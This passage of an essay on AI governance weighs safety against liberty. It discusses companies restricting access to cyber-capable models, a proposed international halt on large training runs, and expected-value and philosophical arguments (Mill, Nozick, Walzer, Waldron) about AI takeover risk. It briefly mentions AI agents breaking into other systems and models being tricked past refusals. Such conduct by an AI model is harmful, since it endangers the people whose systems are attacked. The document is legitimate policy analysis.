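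The ladder has some gaps when applied to AI. It ranks measures by how much they restrict each person, not by how many people they restrict or for how long, so a permanent tax on every firm ranks below a brief ban that affects ten firms. It also works best if a government can adopt stricter measures when milder ones fail. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people will understand the problem better as it develops and can deal with it then, perhaps with AI's help. But if citizens had already lost control over the state, they might be unable to get a stricter law passed. Parliament could guard against this by deciding in advance which measurements would trigger stricter rules.

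*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) makes the more basic criticism that the original ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy. This implies that people are freest when the state does nothing, which is close to the view of liberty as non-interference. The paper proposes a two-sided ladder instead, because an intervention can also increase autonomy. This fits Schelling's hockey players well. But officials may be too quick to believe that their own rules make people freer, so they should have to say whose choices a rule protects and ask those people whether they want it.

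### Who may use the strongest models

Companies also restrict use by deciding who gets their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations.

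Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the restriction continued because a general release would need safeguards against misuse that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built. Such safeguards are hard to build because a hospital's security team and a criminal may ask the same question. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company opened a wider programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

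OpenAI restricted one use of GPT-6 Astra instead of withholding the whole model. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI's approach restricts ordinary users much less. A student can use Astra for physics or translation, whereas in April she could not use Mythos at all. But the approach depends on the model still refusing when people try to trick it, and Anthropic thought nobody had yet found a way to ensure that.

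Neither company coerces anyone in the usual sense, since a customer who gets no access faces no penalty. The restrictions can still be unfair. A small firm that makes accounting software may have the same kinds of flaws in its code as Microsoft has in its own, but without Mythos it cannot find them as easily. If criminals later get a similar model, the firm will have had no head start on fixing them. Anthropic says it will give priority to more infrastructure providers and to the maintainers of critical open-source software, in the United States and abroad. That should help small firms whose products rely on such software, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

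Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* objects that this concentrates power in a barely regulated industry. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that a private company now had powerful ways to break into almost all well-known software. Thieves also have more reason to steal a model that nobody else can match. On Pettit's view of liberty, a security team that cannot do its work without the model may be dominated by Anthropic, even if the company treats it fairly. Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company would reduce that power. So would a second developer with a comparable model and different customers.

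Limits on access could even speed up gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for ordinary people's interests. If only large organisations can use the strongest models, a tenant who challenges her eviction will have a weaker delegate than her landlord's bank has. Once safeguards are reliable enough, limiting only hacking is better than withholding a whole model, because it would not put her at this disadvantage.

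## How to weigh safety against liberty

People who agree on everything a halt would do could still disagree about whether to impose one, because they weigh safety and liberty differently. One test case is a simplified version of MIRI's proposed halt, in which governments ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s, and imprison people who deliberately break the ban.

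### Expected value

One method is to multiply the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be. By this standard, the ban is worthwhile if:

(fall in probability of takeover × loss from takeover) > (rise in probability of permanent tyranny × loss from tyranny) + other costs

The other costs include slower medical research, the price of inspections, and the liberty that people lose even if no tyranny follows.

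In an invented example, the ban cuts the risk of takeover from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the risk of permanent tyranny from 2 to 6 per cent. If the two disasters are equally bad, the ban lowers their combined risk by 2 percentage points, before counting its other drawbacks.

If tyranny is 1.5 times as bad as takeover, the 4-point rise counts as 6 points and cancels the ban's benefit, so any other downside makes the ban a mistake. If the other downsides are worth 1 point, the benefit is canceled when tyranny is only 1.25 times as bad, since (6 − 1) / 4 = 1.25. Some critics of compute controls think permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it might involve vast suffering.

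The assumed 2 per cent risk of tyranny without a ban matters as much as how bad tyranny would be. Scher and colleagues think a halt would carry less authoritarian risk than the present course. Suppose the risk of permanent tyranny is 8 per cent with uncontrolled AI and 6 per cent with the ban. The ban then reduces the risks of both takeover and tyranny. If the two disasters are equally bad, it gains 8 points, 6 from takeover and 2 from tyranny. If tyranny is 1.5 times as bad, the gain rises to 9 points. On these figures, thinking tyranny worse than takeover is a reason to support the ban, and only its other drawbacks count against it.

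Those losses can be large. If takeover would kill the eight billion people now alive, reducing its probability by 2 percentage points would save an expected 160 million lives. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would have prevented one death in ten, the ban would lead to 6 million additional deaths a year, which would cancel out the expected lives saved in about 27 years. MIRI says its halt could last for decades. People who also care about later generations get a different answer, because takeover or permanent tyranny could ruin the future for all of those generations, while a delayed cure would still arrive.

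### Why experts give such different probabilities

Scher and colleagues collect several estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given 10 to 25 per cent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". These are estimates of different events, and a war fought with AI weapons might count towards Amodei's without any takeover.

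In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that MIRI cites, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

In a project reported in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks, to find out why informed people disagree about it. At the end, the median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 per cent in the worried group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. Much of the dispute therefore seems to have been about how soon AI could do such damage.

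The difference is large enough to decide the question. Suppose the ban cuts the risk of takeover by three-fifths, as in the invented example, and raises the risk of tyranny by 4 percentage points.

| Risk of takeover without the ban | Fall in that risk | Result if both disasters are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 points | Gain of 8 points |
| 10% | 6 points | Gain of 2 points |
| 6.7% | 4 points | Breaks even |
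| 0.12% | 0.07 points | Loss of 3.9 points |

Nobody has a record of predicting such events correctly. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying the risk, which may push up the average expert estimate. Executives who profit from AI have a reason to give low estimates, although Amodei's is high.

When safety and liberty are weighed by expected value, neither side has the burden of proof. Both have to estimate the risks, and the better policy is the one with the smaller expected loss. Even a one-in-a-million chance of takeover could justify imprisoning AI researchers if the loss includes every future generation. But critics can make the same argument against a ban on the research, using a one-in-a-million chance that it leads to permanent tyranny. With probabilities this small, the answer may depend on guesses that nobody can check.

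### Mill and the sale of poisons

Many philosophers deny that a government may weigh a researcher's loss of liberty like any other harm. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) holds that society may use force or penalties against a person only to protect others, not for her own good. A probability of harm to others can be enough, so a developer cannot defend a dangerous training run by saying it has not hurt anyone yet. But Mill adds that harm to others does not always justify interfering. For instance, society rightly lets a person succeed in a competitive examination even though her success disappoints the other candidates.

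Mill distrusted powers to prevent crime more than powers to punish it, because officials can describe almost any innocent activity as making some crime easier. Chip monitoring is open to this objection, since a cluster that could train a forbidden model can also be used to forecast the weather.

One of Mill's examples is the sale of poisons. He would ban them if people used them only for murder, but they also have useful purposes, so a ban would restrict innocent buyers too. He also rejects requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, since this would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He would let the law require warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. These rules would hinder honest buyers little while making it hard for a murderer to avoid detection.

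Mill could probably accept a register of AI chips, since it would work much like the register of poison sales he supports. The ban on large training runs looks more like the ban on poisons that he rejects, because a large run might produce a model that designs medicines. He thinks such bans mainly wrong the buyer rather than the seller, so OpenAI's customers would have a stronger complaint than OpenAI.

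But the register of poisons deters murderers because the police can use it to catch them afterwards. After an AI takeover, there might be no police to do this. Defenders of the ban can therefore argue that Mill's milder remedy would not work here.

Mill would also treat people differently according to what they had done. He thinks the law should normally leave drunkards alone, but he would let it place special restrictions on someone convicted of drunken violence. Similarly, a government could restrict a company whose AI agents had broken into other people's systems without yet restricting its competitors. This would be fairer than a general ban, but it would not help if the takeover was another company's first serious accident.

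Under Mill's principle, whoever wants to ban large training runs has to show that the runs endanger others and that milder measures would not be enough. Mill does not say how probable the harm must be. A well-supported estimate of 10 per cent would surely be high enough. A one-in-a-million estimate that nobody could check is different, because officials could make one up for almost any activity they disliked.

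### Nozick on risk and compensation

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from the view that people have natural rights, which others may not normally violate without consent. Risk creates a problem for this view. A woman may not kill her neighbour, but whenever she drives past his house there is a tiny chance that she will. Nozick asks how small the chance must be for her to impose it without violating the neighbour's rights, and he finds no principled answer. A limit based on expected harm would not fit the natural-rights tradition, which holds that stealing a penny violates someone's rights even though it does almost no harm.

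Nozick considers three ways for society to deal with a risky act: ban it, allow it if the person compensates anyone she harms, or allow it if she compensates everyone she puts at risk. Compensation after an AI takeover can't be relied on, because there might be nobody left to pay or receive it. If each of eight billion people would accept $100 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, compensating them all for a single training run that carried this risk would cost the developer $800 billion. Unless the developer could show that the risk was far smaller, a ban would be the only option left.

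Nozick takes an idea from the legal philosopher Charles Fried that could avoid these payments. People might let one another impose ordinary risks of death because everyone gains the same freedom in return. This works fairly well for driving but not for frontier AI, because a farmer in Kenya cannot train a model that puts OpenAI's executives at risk. She might benefit from the company's models, but she does not gain a comparable freedom to impose risks on others.

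Even when a ban is justified, the people it protects may owe compensation to those it restricts. Nozick gives the example of a society that forbids an epileptic to drive. He might have driven all his life without an accident, and almost everybody else is allowed to drive, so the people who gain safety should compensate him for his disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. A manufacturer who is forbidden to use a dangerous process is owed nothing, because he can still make a profit in safer ways.

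OpenAI would be much like the manufacturer, since it could keep selling its existing models. A university that used its chips only for climate research would be more like the epileptic. If it had to move them to a monitored site because other people might misuse theirs, governments should pay for the move. Nozick also allows that a person who loses her only way to earn a living might deserve compensation, which could cover a researcher who had only ever worked on cheaper training methods.

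Nozick admits that it is hard to say which activities count as ordinary, since a dangerous manufacturing process is also a way of earning a living. But compensation provides a rough test of a ban. If the people a ban protects gain less from the added safety than the people it restricts lose, they will not be willing to pay the compensation, and Nozick thinks there should be no ban.

This principle is part of a larger defence of a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the defence fails at every step. Someone who agrees with Warren can still think that the epileptic should be compensated for his taxi fares.

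### Rights that give way in a disaster

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics* describes an absolutist version of this view, on which such acts are wrong whatever the consequences. On a more moderate version, threshold deontology, they are wrong unless avoiding them would have sufficiently terrible consequences. For instance, torturing an innocent person might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand.

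Much of the ban would not need such an exception, because few people think there is a basic right to train a 10^25 FLOP model. Some philosophers also apply the threshold to personal freedoms, so a researcher would not be free to pursue her own projects if doing so led to disaster.

Harsher enforcement is harder to justify. On a "sliding scale" version of the view, a more serious wrong takes a greater danger to justify it. The danger might then be great enough to justify inspecting chips but not imprisoning someone for publishing a paper, let alone bombing a data centre with cleaners inside. The government has to prove that the danger is great enough, and it needs stronger proof for more harmful measures.

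Critics say any threshold is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why it should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. The problem is worse when a disaster is possible but not certain. Suppose the threshold for torture is 1,000 lives and a government counts expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, so the government would be allowed to torture an innocent person to remove that risk, and rights would protect people from very little.

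To avoid this result, a threshold deontologist could also require a minimum probability of disaster. She could not require certainty, since almost nothing is certain, but any lower minimum looks about as arbitrary as the threshold of a thousand lives. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would meet most plausible minimums, but a one-in-a-million chance probably would not.

### Supreme emergency

The philosopher Michael Walzer defends an exception of this kind in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thinks a country may deliberately attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", when it faces an imminent danger that is unusual and horrifying. His example is Britain early in the Second World War, when the government bombed German cities because it feared that the Nazis would win and that it could not stop them by lawful means. Walzer thinks, with some hesitation, that the early bombing was justified, but he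 also calls it a crime and holds those responsible guilty. Most of the bombing had no such excuse because it took place after the danger of a German victory had passed. Governments often keep other emergency powers for too long as well.

Walzer was thinking of human enemies. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the exception could also cover natural dangers. In his hypothetical, a deadly flu is emerging among poor farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks. The farmers know nothing about it, and officials can prevent a pandemic only by isolating them or forcing them to take drugs that sometimes kill. Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's exception could apply, but doubts that it is defensible. AI developers may also mean no harm, but unlike the farmers, they have heard warnings about the danger.

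The danger from AI does not clearly meet Walzer's condition of imminence. MIRI wants a halt to begin well before AI can take over, because a government that waited until the danger was plainly imminent might act too late. Supreme emergency is therefore a poor argument for an early ban. A plan to assassinate engineers would need that argument, but limits on training do not, because they kill nobody.

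Walzer has a separate and looser test for striking first in a war. The enemy must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing for it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. A country building superintelligence might meet the last two conditions, but if it only wanted to cure cancer, it would not intend to harm anyone. MIRI's draft would let members attack it anyway if their other measures had failed.

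Walzer does not allow a government to cause a worse disaster than the one it is trying to prevent, even in a supreme emergency. Sandin replies that officials are least able to judge which disaster would be worse in an emergency, when they have little time and poor information. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, because the attack could start a nuclear war.

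Philosophers also disagree about whether an emergency can justify killing innocent people or only excuse it. Brian Orend compares a threatened country to a terrified man who uses a bystander as a shield. The man does wrong, but others may forgive him because he was acting on animal instinct. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments make these decisions in committees, with time to think. He finds Walzer's exception too vague and replaces it with a much narrower one, which leaves the ban on deliberately killing civilians almost absolute. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer and considers his exception tightly limited already.

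Another worry is that both sides could appeal to the exception. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises this possibility in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*. A government might sincerely believe that its people would survive only if it built superintelligence before a rival. It could then use Walzer's argument to defend breaking the ban.

### Who agreed to the risk, and who agreed to the ban

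AI developers expose billions of people to a risk without asking them. Nozick normally expects people to get consent first, but he considers exceptions where asking would be impossible or cost too much. No company can ask eight billion people, but that alone does not permit it to go ahead, because Nozick also looks for great benefits and excludes acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated.

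A halt would also bind people who never agreed to it. Under MIRI's draft, most countries would have no vote on the limits. A cancer patient might gladly accept a 1 per cent risk of takeover for a better chance of a cure. If the risk were hers alone, Mill would say that others should warn her and let her choose, as they should with a traveller about to cross a bridge that may be unsafe. But her choice would expose everyone else to the same risk.

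Neither AI developers nor supporters of a halt can get everyone's consent, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing out that the other lacks it. But it matters whether people can reverse the outcome later. They can vote to end a ban as long as they still live in a democracy, but they could not undo a takeover or a permanent tyranny.

Polls give some idea of what the public would accept, although answering a poll is not the same as consenting. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In response, 69 per cent said yes. The research group Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 American adults a similar question that also mentioned technology leaders who disagreed, and 51 per cent supported a pause while 25 per cent opposed it.

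In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it.

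These results suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress. They are much weaker evidence of support for the ban, since none of the questions mentioned inspectors, prison or a halt that might last decades. The polls also predate the Hugging Face break-in and covered only people in the United States, who make up 4 per cent of humanity.

### What is wrong with the image of balance

Waldron criticised politicians' common talk of balancing liberty and security in "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance", a 2003 article about the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The image of balance suggests that each person gives up some liberty in return for more safety. But most Americans gave up very little. The government detained and questioned mainly Muslims and foreigners, and the majority hoped to be safer because this minority had lost liberty.

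The ban on large training runs would be fairer in one respect, because if it worked, it would protect everybody from takeover, including the researchers it restricted. But the losses would be very uneven. A retired teacher would lose little except access to better models, whereas a researcher could go to prison for continuing her work. Expected value doesn't reflect these differences, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

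The added risk of tyranny would also be uneven. A dissident would get the same protection from AI as everyone else, but she would be among the first to suffer if her government used the chip register against its critics. Waldron argues that when people lose liberty, officials usually gain power, and that powerful officials threaten people's safety. A government with more control over computing might therefore protect its citizens from AI but put them in more danger from the police.

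He also wants evidence that a restriction will reduce the danger. A ban that careful companies obeyed and reckless ones evaded could reduce both liberty and safety, although the image of a pair of scales suggests that a loss of liberty must increase safety. Macdonald, in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, similarly argues that both the scales and the idea of a trade-off are poor ways to think about anti-terrorism laws.

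Some philosophers object to the image of a balance for the opposite reason. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* argues that safety and liberty cannot be balanced because people need personal safety before they can have any liberty. It suggests asking what people would agree to in an imaginary social contract made for the sake of security. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers the related idea that rights are worth nothing without security.

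People need some safety to enjoy their rights. This is a strong reason to take AI takeover seriously, because a right to free speech would be useless to people whom an AI had killed or conquered. But the safety does not have to be perfect. People spoke, voted and published during the Cold War, when a nuclear war could have killed them on any day. The argument therefore supports a ban much more strongly if the risk it reduces is 10 per cent than if it is 1 in 10,000. The argument also applies to safety from the government, since someone who fears arrest for her opinions is not secure either.

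The people who design a ban can correct some of the unfairness that Waldron describes. They could give more countries a vote on the limits, compensate laboratories that had to move their chips, and apply the same rules to military and civilian projects.
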